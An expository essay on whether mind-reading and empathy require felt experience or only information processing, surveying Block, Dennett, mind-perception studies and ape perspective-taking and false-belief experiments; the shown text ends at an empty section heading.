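# Awareness and Empathy: Does Understanding Other Minds Take More than Information Processing?

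## Awareness, mind-reading and empathy: the terms and the question

Mind-reading, as psychologists and philosophers use the word, means attributing perceptions, beliefs, wishes or feelings to another being and using these to predict what it will do. Tests of this ability are often called "theory of mind" tests. Mind-reading is one part of what people ordinarily call empathy, along with sharing someone's feelings and caring about that person. Humans do all of this while conscious, but philosophers and psychologists disagree about whether consciousness contributes to it and, if so, what it contributes.

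Suppose a thief gets into a warehouse. He notices a camera, then a guard, and then realises that the guard has seen him and expects him to run.

A thief needs only awareness to notice a camera on the wall. He can also reason about it, keeping to the left because it points at the door, without thinking about anyone's mind. If he is in enough of a hurry, he may treat a guard the same way, as a moving obstacle. Mind-reading starts when he realises that the guard has seen him, because seeing is a state of the guard that the thief cannot observe in the way he observes the uniform.

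The guard's expectation is harder to classify. The guard may expect the thief to run much as he would expect a dropped ball to roll, in which case the thief has attributed a belief about a movement. More likely, the guard thinks that the thief *wants* to get away. The thief is then attributing a mental state about a mental state, which is a second-order attribution. Because the wish is his own, he is also estimating how someone else perceives him, which psychologists call meta-perception. Knowing what the guard expects lets the thief do something else, such as walk over and ask where the loading bay is.

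The guard may also be frightened. If the thief works this out, he is using cognitive empathy, which is mind-reading applied to feelings. If the guard's fear makes the thief feel something like fear himself, that is affective empathy. If he keeps his hands in view to calm the guard, and does so for the guard's sake, that is concern. These don't always occur together. A person might recognize someone's fear and use it to threaten them, or come to share the fear and simply want to leave the room.

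Research papers often use "empathy" as loosely as everyone else does. In *Responding to the emotions of others*, Blair (2005) argued that the word covers a loose collection of partly separable systems. He distinguished cognitive empathy, which he equates with theory of mind, from motor empathy, the automatic copying of another's expressions and postures, and emotional empathy, a response to another's emotional displays or bad news. His emotional empathy is close to affective empathy but not quite the same, because some of the studies he reviews measured it through skin conductance, which detects sweating but does not establish what a person feels.

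The thief's behaviour also has a simpler explanation. He may have learned that shouting follows when a guard's head turns and his shoulders stiffen, and he could act on that pattern without attributing sight or belief to the guard. This is behaviour-reading, and it can be fairly sophisticated. *Chimpanzee minds*, a paper on ape cognition, describes how a chimpanzee might group pursed lips and bristling hair under one abstract category, the threat display, and expect charging or hitting to follow. Such an animal generalises, predicts and adjusts its own behaviour. It is hard to test whether it also takes the display to express a state of mind, because a mind-reader and a good behaviour-reader will mostly do the same things.

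### Two senses of awareness

"Awareness" is also ambiguous. In *On a Confusion About a Function of Consciousness*, Block (1994) separated two concepts that the word "consciousness" conflates. Phenomenal consciousness is felt experience, such as what it is like to see red or have a toothache. Block admits that he can only point to it, because he cannot define it without circularity. A state is access-conscious if its content is available to use as a premise in reasoning and to guide action and speech rationally. Block gives speech the least weight of these because he wants to allow that chimpanzees, who cannot report anything in words, may have access-conscious states.

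His main example is blindsight. Damage to the primary visual cortex leaves some people with blind areas in their field of view. When an experimenter flashes a line in such an area and asks what they saw, they answer "nothing". But when pressed to guess whether the line was vertical or horizontal, some patients guess reliably. They have some information about the line, yet they do not reason with it or act on it unprompted. Several writers had concluded that the function of felt experience is to make information usable. Block thinks this is too quick, because blindsight patients lack access to the stimulus as well as experience of it. The missing experience might be why they can't use the information, but showing that would take more than the blindsight case alone.

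It is easy to make the same mistake about mind-reading. A person who works out what a guard believes is normally conscious in both senses, so anyone who argues that "consciousness" matters for the task has to specify which sense they mean. It is close to a truism that the thief must have information about the guard available for use, but the claim that he must also feel something is a substantial one.

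An information-processing description covers how a system turns inputs into outputs through operations on internal states, and leaves out whether the system feels anything. Edge detection in the eye, a search through chess moves and the updating of a belief all fit this description. Access-consciousness fits it too, since Block defines it by what a content does within a system. Whether felt experience does too is contested. Block thinks the concept of felt experience is distinct from any functional concept, but he allows that science may find experience itself to be a form of information processing. Block (1996), in *How Not To Find the Neural Correlate of Consciousness*, compares this to water and H2O, which are two concepts of one substance. Atkinson and Davies (1995), replying to Block's original article in *Consciousness without conflation*, held that information-processing theories cannot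 fully explain felt experience. By contrast, Clark claims in *Access and Qualia* that in at least one kind of case, given the facts about access, nobody can conceive of the experience being absent.

This complicates the question of whether understanding other minds takes more than information processing. If felt experience is itself a kind of information processing, then understanding minds could require experience and still require nothing beyond information processing.

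Another possibility is that felt experience plays a real part in how humans read minds but is not required for mind-reading, because another kind of system could use something else. Block's comparison is a computer that runs on water flowing through pipes and valves. An electrical computer could perhaps carry out the same computation without water, but it would be silly to infer that the water in the hydraulic computer does nothing.

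Philosophers often put the issue in terms of zombies, imagined beings that function exactly as humans do but feel nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Zombies* (2003) defines them more strictly, as also matching humans in every physical respect. Hardly anyone thinks zombies exist, but many philosophers think they are conceivable and some think they are possible. Block declines to say whether a being could process information as humans do without having experience, because he thinks too little is known about what experience is and does.

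### Counting the orders

Mind-reading comes in layers, and the standard way of counting them goes back to the philosopher Daniel Dennett. In *Conditions of Personhood* (1976), he asked what something must be like to count as a person, starting from the much wider class of intentional systems. An intentional system is anything whose behaviour one can predict, at least sometimes, by attributing beliefs and desires to it and assuming that it acts rationally on them. Dennett calls this way of predicting behaviour the intentional stance. His definition is deliberately broad. It includes a chess computer and, barely, a potted ivy that "seeks" the light around a corner, whether or not the ivy really wants anything.

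A first-order intentional system has beliefs and desires, but none about beliefs and desires. A second-order system also has beliefs or desires about the beliefs and desires of others, or about its own. The thief needs only to be a first-order system to believe that the camera points at the door. When he believes that the guard sees him, he is a second-order system, and when he believes that the guard thinks he wants to escape, he is a third-order one. Dennett counts the thief's own belief as a layer, so the order of the system is one higher than the order of the attribution, and a second-order attribution requires a third-order system.

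Dennett's rule for deciding what order an animal has reached is to ascribe the lowest order that accounts for its behaviour. A dog that begs for supper may believe that begging produces supper, and we need not add that it wants its master to believe it is hungry. Deception looks like better evidence of a higher order, but it may also have a simpler explanation. Dennett reports a letter from a man whose dog wanted his chair. The dog whimpered without success, then went to the front door and scratched at it. When the man got up to let her out, she ran back and took the chair. She may have intended him to believe that she wanted to go out, which would be third-order, or she may only have learned that scratching makes him walk to the door, and so have treated him as a mechanism with a known response. Dennett thinks that only a novel trick, such as running to the window and growling at nothing,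 would require the third-order explanation.

Dennett's condition of reciprocity builds on this by requiring that a person be able to return the stance others take towards them. A chess player who predicts the computer's moves by asking what it wants and believes takes the intentional stance towards it. Reciprocity would require the computer to do the same to the player. This takes at least second-order intentions, and Dennett requires third-order intentions for full reciprocity. Suppose a father leaves out the china that his daughter has broken, so that his wife will find it. He means to change what his wife believes, but the plan works whether or not she realises that he meant her to see it, so there is no encounter between them. Telling her would be different, because a speaker intends the listener to recognise his intention.

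Dennett remarks that he has not had to invoke consciousness of any kind so far. In his scheme it comes in later, as a special self-consciousness that depends on language and reciprocity. This claim matters to the dispute about experience, but it rests on a particular idea of what it is to have a belief. Dennett counts a bird that feigns a broken wing to lure a predator from its nest as a second-order system, although the trick is instinctive and the bird need not represent the predator's beliefs. For him, it is enough that describing the bird this way explains why the trick works. Anyone who thinks understanding has to go on inside the bird will reply that Dennett has shown only how far one can *describe* a creature as understanding minds before mentioning consciousness.

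Wilson (1984), in *Functionalism and Moral Personhood*, raised a version of this worry against Dennett's account of who counts morally. If usefulness settles whether something has an intention, a chess machine can easily qualify for a third-order one, since a player may find it useful to suppose that the machine intends him to believe that it is following a certain plan. Yet a small infant, whom nobody wants to exclude, fails Dennett's conditions. The chess example is also relevant here because the order of an intention measures how complicated the attribution is, but not what a thing must have inside it to deserve one.

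### The question about the chimpanzee

Two years after Dennett's essay, Premack and Woodruff (1978) took the issue into the laboratory. They asked whether the chimpanzee has a theory of mind, meaning that it imputes mental states to itself and to others. They called this a theory because mental states can't be observed directly and can be used to make predictions. They set aside embedded cases such as "Mary knows that John thinks he will win", so their question concerned the second of Dennett's orders.

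Their subject was Sarah, a fourteen-year-old chimpanzee. She watched thirty-second videotapes of a man in a cage struggling to reach bananas, which hung too high in one tape and lay outside the bars in another. The experimenters froze the tape before the end and offered her two photographs, one of which showed a solution. She chose correctly on 21 of 24 trials, and all three errors were on one problem, in which the man had to lift cement blocks off a box. Premack and Woodruff proposed that she thought that the man wanted the bananas and that he knew how to get them.

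Premack and Woodruff saw two serious alternatives to this reading. Sarah might merely have been completing a familiar sequence, which requires no thought about the man's mind. Or she might have put herself in his place and picked what she would do there. They called this "empathy", though it involves no sharing of feelings. It is now usually called simulation, which means understanding someone else by applying one's own mental processes to their situation. They varied the actor to separate simulation from theory. Sarah chose the photograph of a good outcome eight times out of eight when the actor was her favourite trainer. When the actor was an acquaintance she showed no affection for, she chose the good outcome twice out of eight, and otherwise picked a mishap or a stick that was too short.

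Premack and Woodruff took this to count against simulation, since Sarah's choice depended on who was in trouble. It seems to show that she was not just solving the problem for herself. But it is better evidence of what she wanted to happen to the two men than of what she thought either of them believed, and further tests showed that she also liked some photographs better than others. Another experiment tested the attribution of knowledge more directly by comparing Sarah's choices for a four-year-old girl and a woman on the same six tasks. She picked the correct solution five times out of six for each. The experimenters called the result indeterminate, partly because children of about that age can do all six tasks. They guessed that apes would be able to attribute wants before they could attribute knowledge. Twenty years later, Heyes (1998), in *Theory of mind in nonhuman primates*, judged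 that this line of work had made no substantial progress.

### Two questions

This disagreement is partly about apes and partly about words. It helps to separate two questions. One is the conceptual question of whether anything without felt experience could count as understanding another mind. Imagine a system that correctly attributes beliefs and fears to people, predicts what they will do and tracks how it comes across to them, but feels nothing. One person will say that it understands them, while another will say that it has an excellent model of them but no understanding. Further tests of the system's behaviour won't settle this, since a zombie would pass any test that a human passes.

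The other question, an empirical one, is which of these abilities actually occur without which others. The definition of mind-reading above leaves out experience so that it doesn't settle in advance whether mind-reading can occur without it. Affective empathy means *feeling* something like what another feels, so the claim that a being without experience lacks it follows from the definition and is not an empirical finding.

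That leaves six combinations of felt experience, mind-reading and affective empathy. One is experience alone, which would fit an animal that feels pain but takes no account of other minds. The table below lists the other five, each with a candidate whose placement is debatable.

| Felt experience | Mind-reading | Affective empathy | Candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Ape |
| Yes | No | Yes | Rat |
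| Yes | Yes | No | Person with psychopathy |
| No | Yes | No | Language model |
| No | No | No | Chess program |

Psychologists speak of a dissociation when one ability is present without another. An example is a person with psychopathy who reads other people well but does not share their distress. If this description is right, felt experience is not *sufficient* for affective empathy, even with mind-reading added. But the case does not show that experience is *unnecessary* for empathy of any kind, because the person still has felt experience.

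A double dissociation, where each of two abilities occurs without the other, supports a stronger conclusion. Blair argued that autism mainly impairs theory of mind, while psychopathy impairs emotional empathy and leaves theory of mind intact. If he is right, this is good evidence that the two abilities depend on partly separate systems. But everyone in both groups is conscious, so the comparison cannot show what either ability would be like in a being that is not conscious.

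To show that mind-reading is possible without experience, we need good grounds for thinking that something reads minds and that it has no experience. A language model is the obvious candidate. Its answers may be grounds for thinking that it reads minds, but they are poor grounds for thinking that it lacks experience. And anyone who holds that understanding requires experience will deny that the model reads minds once they accept that it has no experience.

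Blindsight is an intermediate case. Blair describes a patient, G.Y., who lost sight on one side after brain damage at the age of eight. He had some ability to tell facial expressions apart in his blind field, and his amygdala, a brain structure involved in emotional learning, responded differently to fearful and happy faces shown there. So some of the processing that contributes to empathy can apparently happen without the person consciously seeing the face. But G.Y. had felt fear himself and had seen it on other people's faces for years in his intact field of vision, so his case doesn't show whether a system that had never felt anything could learn to do the same.

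## How we recognise that something has a mind

Before the thief in the warehouse can work out what the guard believes, he has to take the guard to have a mind. A shop dummy in a guard's uniform would have no beliefs to work out. People normally take this step so quickly that they don't notice it. They rely on cues such as movement that starts without a push, eyes that turn towards things, speech, and replies that depend on what one has just said or done. None of these cues guarantees a mind, since an automatic door responds to whoever walks up to it and a recorded announcement is speech.

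### Triangles that chase and hide

In *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior*, Heider and Simmel (1944) removed almost every cue except movement. They made a film of about two and a half minutes in which a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc move around a rectangle with a flap that opens like a door. They showed it twice to each of three groups of undergraduate women.

They told the first group, 34 women, only to write down what happened in the film. One woman described it almost entirely in geometrical terms, though she eventually called the large triangle "he". The other 33 described living things, mostly people but in two cases birds. Nineteen told a connected story, such as one about a man who has arranged to meet a girl and finds she has brought another man.

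The answers from Heider and Simmel's second group show how much the movements limited the ways viewers interpreted the film. Thirty-five of the 36 women described the large triangle with words like "aggressive" or "bully", and 33 thought the disc went into the house because it was afraid or wanted protection. This group had been told to treat the shapes as people, so their answers don't show what anyone would do unprompted. The third group, of 44, watched the film backwards. All but two still described human actions, but their stories varied much more.

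Heider and Simmel traced these interpretations to measurable features. The large triangle seems to win the fight, for instance, because it hits more often and the small one ends up motionless against the wall. We would expect this if recognition is a computation over cues. But the experiment doesn't show that the women *believed* anyone was there. Presumably none of them thought a piece of cardboard could get angry, even though they described it that way.

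A person can also see the shapes move without seeing them as characters. *Taking an "Intentional Stance" on Moral Psychology* describes a patient, SM, who had damage to the amygdala on both sides of her brain. She described the film of moving shapes mainly in terms of movement, with far fewer social and emotional words than healthy viewers used. One patient is weak evidence about what the amygdala does, but her case suggests that seeing a shape move and seeing someone chase are separate abilities. The second starts early. The paper also reports that infants of six to ten months, after watching one shape push a struggling circle up a hill and another shove it back down, preferred to reach for the helper.

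### Three ways to predict a chess computer

People can also deliberately treat a thing as having a mind, by taking the intentional stance. *Intentional Systems* (Dennett, 1971) compares this stance with two other ways of predicting behaviour, using the example of a person who plays chess against a computer and tries to guess its next move.

If the player knows the program, she can predict the machine's move by following the instructions herself. Dennett calls this the design stance. It requires no physics, only the assumption that each part works as designed, and people rely on it when they expect a typewriter's bell to ring near the margin. From the physical stance, she would instead use the machine's actual state and the laws of nature to trace the energy from the keys through the circuits to the printed reply. This would work in principle but take far too long. People mostly use the physical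 stance for breakdowns, as when they predict that a computer will do nothing because it isn't plugged in.

Dennett thought that the best chess computers of 1971 were already so complex that even their designers couldn't predict their moves from the program. A player therefore has to use the intentional stance. She works out the most rational move, given the machine's goals, the rules and the information it has, and assumes that the machine will make it. That information may include facts about the player. Dennett's prediction, for example, might depend on whether he thinks the computer knows that he can't see four moves ahead. Whether a chess program actually models its opponent is a separate question. The method fails when the program is badly designed and misses the best move, much as the design stance fails when a part breaks.

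For Dennett, the choice of stance is practical. One person can take the intentional stance toward a computer as its opponent, the design stance as its programmer and the physical stance as its repairman without contradicting herself. The choice doesn't depend on whether the computer is conscious, so success with the intentional stance isn't evidence that it has felt experience. Dennett also said that he wasn't equating our attitude to the computer with our attitude to a creature we think is conscious.

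People may shift from one attitude to the other. Theriault and Young describe an experiment in which Waytz and colleagues showed people videos of robots doing chores and paid some of them for correctly predicting what the robot would do next. The paid viewers attributed more of a mind to the robots than viewers who simply watched, on ratings that covered intentions, consciousness and emotion. They did not need to attribute consciousness or emotion to the robots to predict what they would do.

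### The phenomenal stance

Theriault and Young use the example of a chess computer to show what the intentional stance leaves out. A player can attribute beliefs and goals to the computer without owing it anything, so if she gets bored with it, she can take it apart and turn it into a toaster.

Philip Robbins and Anthony Jack argued in 2006 that people have a second attitude, which they called the phenomenal stance, in which they regard something as a subject of experience whose feelings matter. Theriault and Young connect this proposal with Dennett's observation that when people judge a man insane, they stop holding him responsible for his actions but don't conclude that they may treat him badly. People still care about him after they stop seeing him as a rational agent, but have no such concern for the chess computer, which is rational in a sense. Robbins and Jack also appealed to clinical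 evidence from autism and psychopathy, which is harder to interpret.

A study published the next year is consistent with this. In *Dimensions of Mind Perception*, Gray, Gray and Wegner (2007) asked visitors to a website to compare thirteen characters, two at a time. The characters included adults, a baby, a fetus, a man in a persistent vegetative state, a dead woman, a dog, a frog, God and a sociable robot named Kismet. Each survey covered all 78 pairs for one of eighteen mental capacities, such as feeling pain, or one of six personal judgements, such as which character one would rather save. In all, 2,040 people completed 2,399 surveys.

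Gray and colleagues then looked for capacities whose ratings rose and fell together across the characters, and found two groups. The first, which they named experience, covered hunger, fear, pain, pleasure and seven others. The second, agency, covered self-control, morality, memory, planning and three others. Respondents rated normal adults high on both and the dead woman low on both. They rated God high on agency and low on experience. They rated the fetus and the man in a vegetative state low on agency and middling on experience, according to Harvard's *What does it mean to have a mind?* (2007), a news report on the study.

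The two dimensions also correlated with different moral judgements. The pain respondents expected to feel if they harmed a character correlated at 0.85 with its experience and only 0.26 with its agency. The punishment they thought it deserved for causing a death correlated at 0.82 with agency and 0.22 with experience. These figures rest on only thirteen characters, and a single scale from less mind to more would have captured 88% of the variation in the capacity ratings. Still, the split between experience and agency is roughly where Robbins and Jack would put it.

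Two of the eighteen capacities matter particularly for empathy. Respondents' ratings of "understanding how others are feeling", which is cognitive empathy, correlated mainly with agency, as did planning and self-control. Consciousness fell almost exactly between the two dimensions. That may be partly because Gray and colleagues described it to respondents as "having experiences and being aware of things", which combines the two senses of awareness that Block separated.

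Weisman, Dweck and Markman (2017), in *Rethinking people's conceptions of mental life*, doubted that the survey had measured what people think a mind consists of. They thought it showed how people compare characters, which may differ from how people group mental capacities. They replicated its results, then tried another method, in which participants rated a being such as a beetle or a robot on forty capacities. The capacities fell into three groups: bodily ones such as hunger and pain, social and emotional ones such as pride and guilt, and a third group that included seeing, remembering and working towards a goal. Understanding how others feel was now in the same group as pride and guilt. So whether ordinary people think of cognitive empathy as more like planning or more like having emotions depends on how researchers ask them.

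### Do people have a concept of felt experience?

Wyrwa (2025), in *The bad and the good about the phenomenal stance*, raises a more basic problem. The phenomenal stance requires ordinary people to recognise that others have felt experience, but research on how non-philosophers talk about consciousness suggests that they lack a concept of felt experience. Wyrwa adds that defenders of the stance often conflate felt states with emotional ones, though some conscious states aren't emotional and some emotions may not be conscious. He also reports experiments in which attributing certain conscious states to someone made that person seem less deserving of moral concern. He proposes that moral concern instead follows from attributing emotions, moods and similar states to others, which he calls the affective stance.

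The drift he complains of is visible in the literature. Friedman and Jack describe the phenomenal stance as emotionally engaged thinking about others, accompanied by a particular pattern of activity in two brain networks. This is much narrower than regarding something as a subject of experience. The survey by Gray and colleagues cannot be used to choose between the two descriptions, because none of its eighteen capacities was a plain sensory experience like seeing red. The studies by Weisman and colleagues did include seeing and hearing, and people grouped these with memory rather than with pain.

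A defender of the stance could reply that nobody needs a philosopher's concept to respond to pain. A child who sees that a dog is hurting already treats it as a subject of experience. This seems right, but it defends the stance only for states that feel good or bad, and Wyrwa's affective stance covers nearly the same states.

The missing concept is also a practical problem for surveys. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), which surveyed 825 US adults and 582 AI researchers in May 2024, defined subjective experience for respondents as "the ability to experience the world from a single point of view", including perceiving and feeling. It is hard to know whether they answered with that definition in mind or were thinking of something more familiar.

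### Analogy and direct perception

None of this shows whether people are justified in seeing minds where they do. The traditional defence is the argument from analogy, which John Stuart Mill stated in 1865. Mill knows that when something injures his body he has a feeling, and that the feeling makes him cry out. He sees other people suffer injuries and hears them cry out, but can't observe any feeling in between. Since their bodies and behaviour resemble his, he infers that they have the feeling too.

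The standard objection to Mill is that he generalises from his own case to everyone else's. Someone who finds a pistol in one office drawer has little reason to think that every drawer contains one. Mill could answer that he has observed the link between injury, feeling and cry thousands of times, but he has observed it only in himself. A more promising argument is that feelings best explain what other people do. People share the same kind of nervous system and the same ancestry, so it would be strange if only one of them felt anything.

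That reply is weaker the less something resembles a person. A language model resembles a person in very little besides the sentences it writes, and its training on human writing would explain those sentences whether or not it feels anything.

Phenomenologists, who start by carefully describing experience as people live it, reject the assumption that we first perceive bodies and then infer minds. In *The Nature of Sympathy*, Max Scheler argued that we see the joy in a smile and the shame in a blush. He pointed out that babies respond to expressions long before they could reason by analogy. People also mostly feel their own faces from the inside and see other people's from the outside, so they are badly placed to notice the resemblance on which an analogy would depend. The contemporary philosopher Dan Zahavi, who defends a similar view, grants that nobody else has access to a person's sadness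 in the way that she does, but thinks this is part of what makes it *hers* and doesn't mean that it is hidden.

Scheler's account describes Heider and Simmel's viewers better than Mill's does, because they apparently just saw a bully. But there was no bully, so the case also shows the limits of Scheler's view. His defenders can reply that people also misjudge the lengths of lines, and nobody concludes that they never see lengths. That is a fair reply, but we still need a way to tell when the perception is trustworthy, and its directness doesn't provide one. Directness doesn't rule out information processing either. An emotion may look immediate to the perceiver because her brain has already processed the information.

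### Where recognition goes wrong

In 1997 the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, was in a strong position against IBM's computer Deep Blue when it made a suicidal rook move and resigned soon afterwards. Theriault and Young retell the story from a book by Nate Silver. Kasparov had used the design stance to beat the machine in an earlier contest. He knew that it relied on an archive of past games for its openings, so he played rare ones. Nothing he knew about the design explained the rook move. It seemed possible that the machine was hiding its abilities, or could see much further ahead than anyone had thought. In the next game he accused IBM of letting a grandmaster choose its moves. The rook move was actually the result of a bug, in which the program failed to settle on a move and picked one at random.

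Chatbots provide much richer cues than a rook, because they talk and their replies fit what one has just said. *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2024) found that one in five US adults in 2023 believed that some AI was already sentient, and that 38% supported legal rights for sentient AI. The first figure is about AI in general and predates several generations of chatbots. It also measures stated beliefs, and someone who answers "no" may still apologise to a chatbot for being rude. Newer figures need care too, because *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) found substantial differences between a nationally representative sample from 2024 and volunteers from an online recruitment platform. Calling the one in five mistaken also assumes that no AI is sentient, which is much less certain than that cardboard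 triangles are not sentient.

People also fail to see minds that are there. Weisman and colleagues point out that people throughout history have justified oppression by claiming that some people lack certain mental capacities. A nineteenth-century medical journal, for example, claimed that Black women could bear surgery nearly as well as dogs and rabbits. Missing cues are unlikely to explain this belief, since the doctors who held it could see these women's faces and hear them speak and cry out. The doctors presumably also expected the women to understand and follow instructions, so they were taking the intentional stance while discounting the women's pain.

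## Tracking what another sees and knows: experiments with apes

The simplest thing to work out about another mind is what it can see. Suppose the thief in the warehouse has left his torch on a crate. To tell whether the guard can see it, the thief needs to know where the guard is standing, which way the guard is facing and whether anything blocks the line from the guard's eyes to the torch. This is a geometry problem, and the thief can solve it without thinking about how the torch looks to the guard.

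Working out what the guard *knows* also takes memory. If the guard was watching when the thief put the torch down, he still knows where it is after he turns away, so the thief has to remember who saw what. If an accomplice then moves the torch behind the guard's back, the thief has to attribute a false belief to the guard, which means keeping track of both where the torch is and where the guard will look for it.

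Psychologists define Level 1 perspective-taking as knowing that another person can see something one can't see oneself, or the other way round. Level 2 is knowing how the thing looks from the other side, for example that a 6 chalked on the floor looks like a 9 to the person opposite. Most of the experiments with apes concern Level 1.

### Competing for fruit

Chimpanzees did badly in early laboratory tests of whether they track what others see. They begged from a person facing them rather than one with her back turned, but when one of two people had a bucket over his head, they begged from either. Hare, Call and Tomasello (2001), in *Do chimpanzees know what conspecifics know?*, suggested that the situation was too strange for them. Chimpanzees mostly compete for food that one animal can keep to itself, and most probably never meet anyone who wants to help them find it.

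The year before, Hare, Call and colleagues (2000), in *Chimpanzees know what conspecifics do and do not see*, had turned the test into a competition. They put a dominant and a subordinate chimpanzee in rooms on either side of a middle room and raised both doors a little, so that each could watch a person put down two pieces of food and see the other chimpanzee watching. In the important trials, one piece lay in the open and the other lay on the subordinate's side of a small barrier, where the dominant couldn't see it. Dominants took nearly all the food they could easily see and reach, so a subordinate that knew what its rival could see should have gone for the hidden piece. Subordinates went for the hidden piece much more often than the visible one.

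A subordinate might have waited to see which way the dominant went and then gone the other way. To prevent this, the experimenters gave the subordinate a small head start, and on some trials they kept the dominant's door shut so that the subordinate had no behaviour to watch.

The 2001 experiments used the same method to study knowledge. Nine subordinates each competed for one piece of fruit, which a person put behind one of two cloth bags. The fruit was always on the subordinate's side, and the subordinate watched the person hide it. In one condition the dominant's door stayed shut, so the dominant didn't know where the fruit was. In another the dominant saw the fruit go behind one bag, but didn't see the person move it to the other. Each condition had a control in which the dominant saw everything. When the subordinate chose, it saw the same scene in all four conditions, with fruit behind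 one bag and a closed door across the room, so any difference in its behavior had to come from something it remembered.

Subordinates got more fruit when the dominant had missed the hiding or the move. In both comparisons, eight of the nine animals scored differently in the two conditions, all in the predicted direction. The subordinates did not improve over the four sessions, which counts against the idea that they learned a trick during the experiment. In a further experiment, the dominant watched the hiding, but on some trials the experimenters then replaced that dominant with another that had seen nothing. Subordinates got more fruit on the trials with a replacement, which suggests that they remembered which animal had been watching.

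In another failed experiment, Hare and colleagues hid two pieces of fruit, and the dominant knew where to find only one of them. The subordinates showed no reliable preference for the other piece. The experimenters thought this was partly because eight of the ten dominants had started following the subordinate to whichever bag it chose, which made what the dominant knew irrelevant. This is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the results. This was also the only one of the 2001 experiments in which subordinates had to choose between two pieces of food rather than decide whether to risk going for one.

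### Choosing the hidden food or ending up with it

Karin-D'Arcy and Povinelli (2002), in *Do Chimpanzees Know What Each Other See?*, tried to repeat the experiments from 2000 with seven chimpanzees in Louisiana. The subordinate chimpanzees again got the hidden food more often than the visible food. But in a test with six subordinates, the researchers recorded which piece each animal reached for first, and found that three favoured the hidden piece and three favoured the visible one. The subordinates had got the hidden food more often because the dominant typically took the visible piece.

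Karin-D'Arcy and Povinelli also suggested a simpler reason why a subordinate might prefer food beside a barrier. Low-ranking chimpanzees are used to eating at the edges while others take the food in the open. If this habit explained the preference, a barrier turned sideways, which hides nothing, should attract them just as much. Five of six animals favoured the food beside a sideways barrier, compared with four of six when the barrier hid the food. But the sideways preference was no longer clear when the researchers repeated the experiment, so the results don't give this explanation much support either.

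Their testing area was also smaller than the original one, and the pieces of food were closer together, which may matter. Braeuer, Call and Tomasello, in *Chimpanzees really know what others can see in a competitive situation*, found the preference for hidden food again, but it depended on the space in which the animals competed. They think the layout affects how intense the competition is, and therefore which strategy a subordinate uses.

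A habit of eating near barriers can't explain the 2001 results, because the fruit was behind a bag in every condition. But counting who got the food is a problem there too, because a dominant that knows where the fruit is can go straight to it, while one that doesn't may search behind the wrong bag. A subordinate would therefore tend to get more fruit when the dominant didn't know where it was, even if the subordinate's own behaviour was the same in both cases.

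How often the subordinates held back is a better measure. They held back significantly more when the dominant had seen the fruit go in than when its door had stayed shut. However, the sight of a dominant glaring through the gap might have put them off. Hare and colleagues rejected this explanation by pointing to the trials in which the fruit was moved, where the dominant had watched at least part of the hiding in both conditions. In those trials, six of seven subordinates held back more when the dominant was fully informed, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.109). The difference in approaches when the experimenters swapped the dominants was not significant either. These results all point the same way, but the evidence about the subordinates' *choices* is weaker than the amounts of fruit suggest.

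### False beliefs about King Kong

To understand a false belief, an animal has to expect someone to act on something the animal knows is untrue. Children usually pass the standard tests only after the age of four. In a typical test, one doll puts a marble in a basket and leaves, another doll moves it to a box, and the child has to say where the first doll will look. Apes repeatedly failed versions in which they had to choose food. Kaminski, Call and Tomasello (2008) concluded that chimpanzees know what others know but not what they believe.

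In 2016, Krupenye, Kano and colleagues tested apes with a method designed for infants, which measures only where the viewer looks (*Great apes anticipate that other individuals will act according to false beliefs*). They showed short films to chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans and tracked their eyes with an infrared device. In one film, a man pursues King Kong, an ape-like character, who hides in one of two haystacks. Kong moves to the other haystack, and later leaves altogether while the man is away. The man comes back and walks towards the space between the haystacks. An ape that expects him to act on his false belief should look at the haystack where he thinks Kong is.

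The researchers made two versions. In one, the man sees Kong move from one haystack to the other and misses only the escape, so he should search the haystack Kong used last. In the other, he misses the move as well, so he should search the haystack Kong used first. An ape that always looked at the first hiding place, or always at the last, would be wrong in one version. An ape that looked for Kong himself would have no reason to look at either haystack.

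Of 40 apes, 30 looked at one of the haystacks, and 20 of these looked first at the correct one. This was not significantly more than the 15 expected by chance (p = 0.098). The result was clearer for a second film, in which Kong steals a stone and hides it in one of two boxes. There, 17 of 22 first looks were correct (p = 0.016). The 29 apes that took part in both experiments made significantly more correct first looks than incorrect ones overall (p = 0.001).

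Heyes had already offered a different explanation for infants' success in a test of this kind. She proposed that they may not notice the object moving while the person isn't paying attention, and then look where they themselves think it is. Krupenye and colleagues found in the eye-tracking data that their apes had followed these movements closely. Heyes has also suggested that general processes of attention and memory can imitate mind-reading, which she calls submentalizing. In *A test of the submentalizing hypothesis*, Krupenye, Kano and colleagues (2017) tested this with a control that used inanimate objects, and the result counted against her suggestion.

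Apes' actions also provide some evidence. In *Great apes distinguish true from false beliefs in an interactive helping task*, Buttelmann and colleagues (2017) reported that apes as a group passed a false-belief test based on helping, which one-year-old children also pass. That makes it less likely that the looking results are a quirk of eye tracking. But researchers have had trouble repeating the original looking experiment with humans, especially the version in which the person misses both movements. If the method is unreliable in humans, we should be cautious about using it to draw conclusions about apes.

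### Pointing for someone who doesn't know

Most of the experiments so far involve rivals, real or on film. In *Bonobos point more for ignorant than knowledgeable social partners*, Townrow and Krupenye (2025) asked whether bonobos also keep track of what a helpful person knows. A bonobo watched someone hide a treat under one of several cups. Townrow, the bonobo's partner, either watched too or had a barrier blocking his view. He then asked where the food was and waited ten seconds. If he found the treat, the bonobo got it.

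Smithsonian Magazine's *When Bonobos Know What You Don't, They'll Tell You* reports that a bonobo that had seen Townrow watch the food being hidden generally waited for him to hand it over. When he had not seen where it was hidden, the bonobo quickly pointed to the right cup. There were 24 trials in each condition. According to a press report quoted in Slashdot's *Bonobos Can Tell When They Know Something You Don't*, the bonobos pointed 1.5 seconds sooner on average, and in about 20 per cent more trials, when he didn't know where the food was.

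Only three bonobos took part. Catherine Crockford, a researcher in Lyon, told Michigan Public (2025) that at least two of them showed the effect, and called the study a valuable contribution. Tauzin was more skeptical in *Communicative mentalization is limited in nonhuman great apes*, citing experiments with considerably larger samples, in which earlier experience could not have helped the apes. He argued that communicating based on what others know may be specific to humans.

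Earlier experience matters because a bonobo could succeed by following a simple rule of pointing whenever the person was behind a barrier while the food was hidden. A bonobo that has spent years around people may have learned that pointing works in that situation. A more informative experiment would test what bonobos expect a person who doesn't know where the food is to do *without* their help, such as whether they are surprised if he picks the right cup out of fifty at the first attempt.

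### The logical problem

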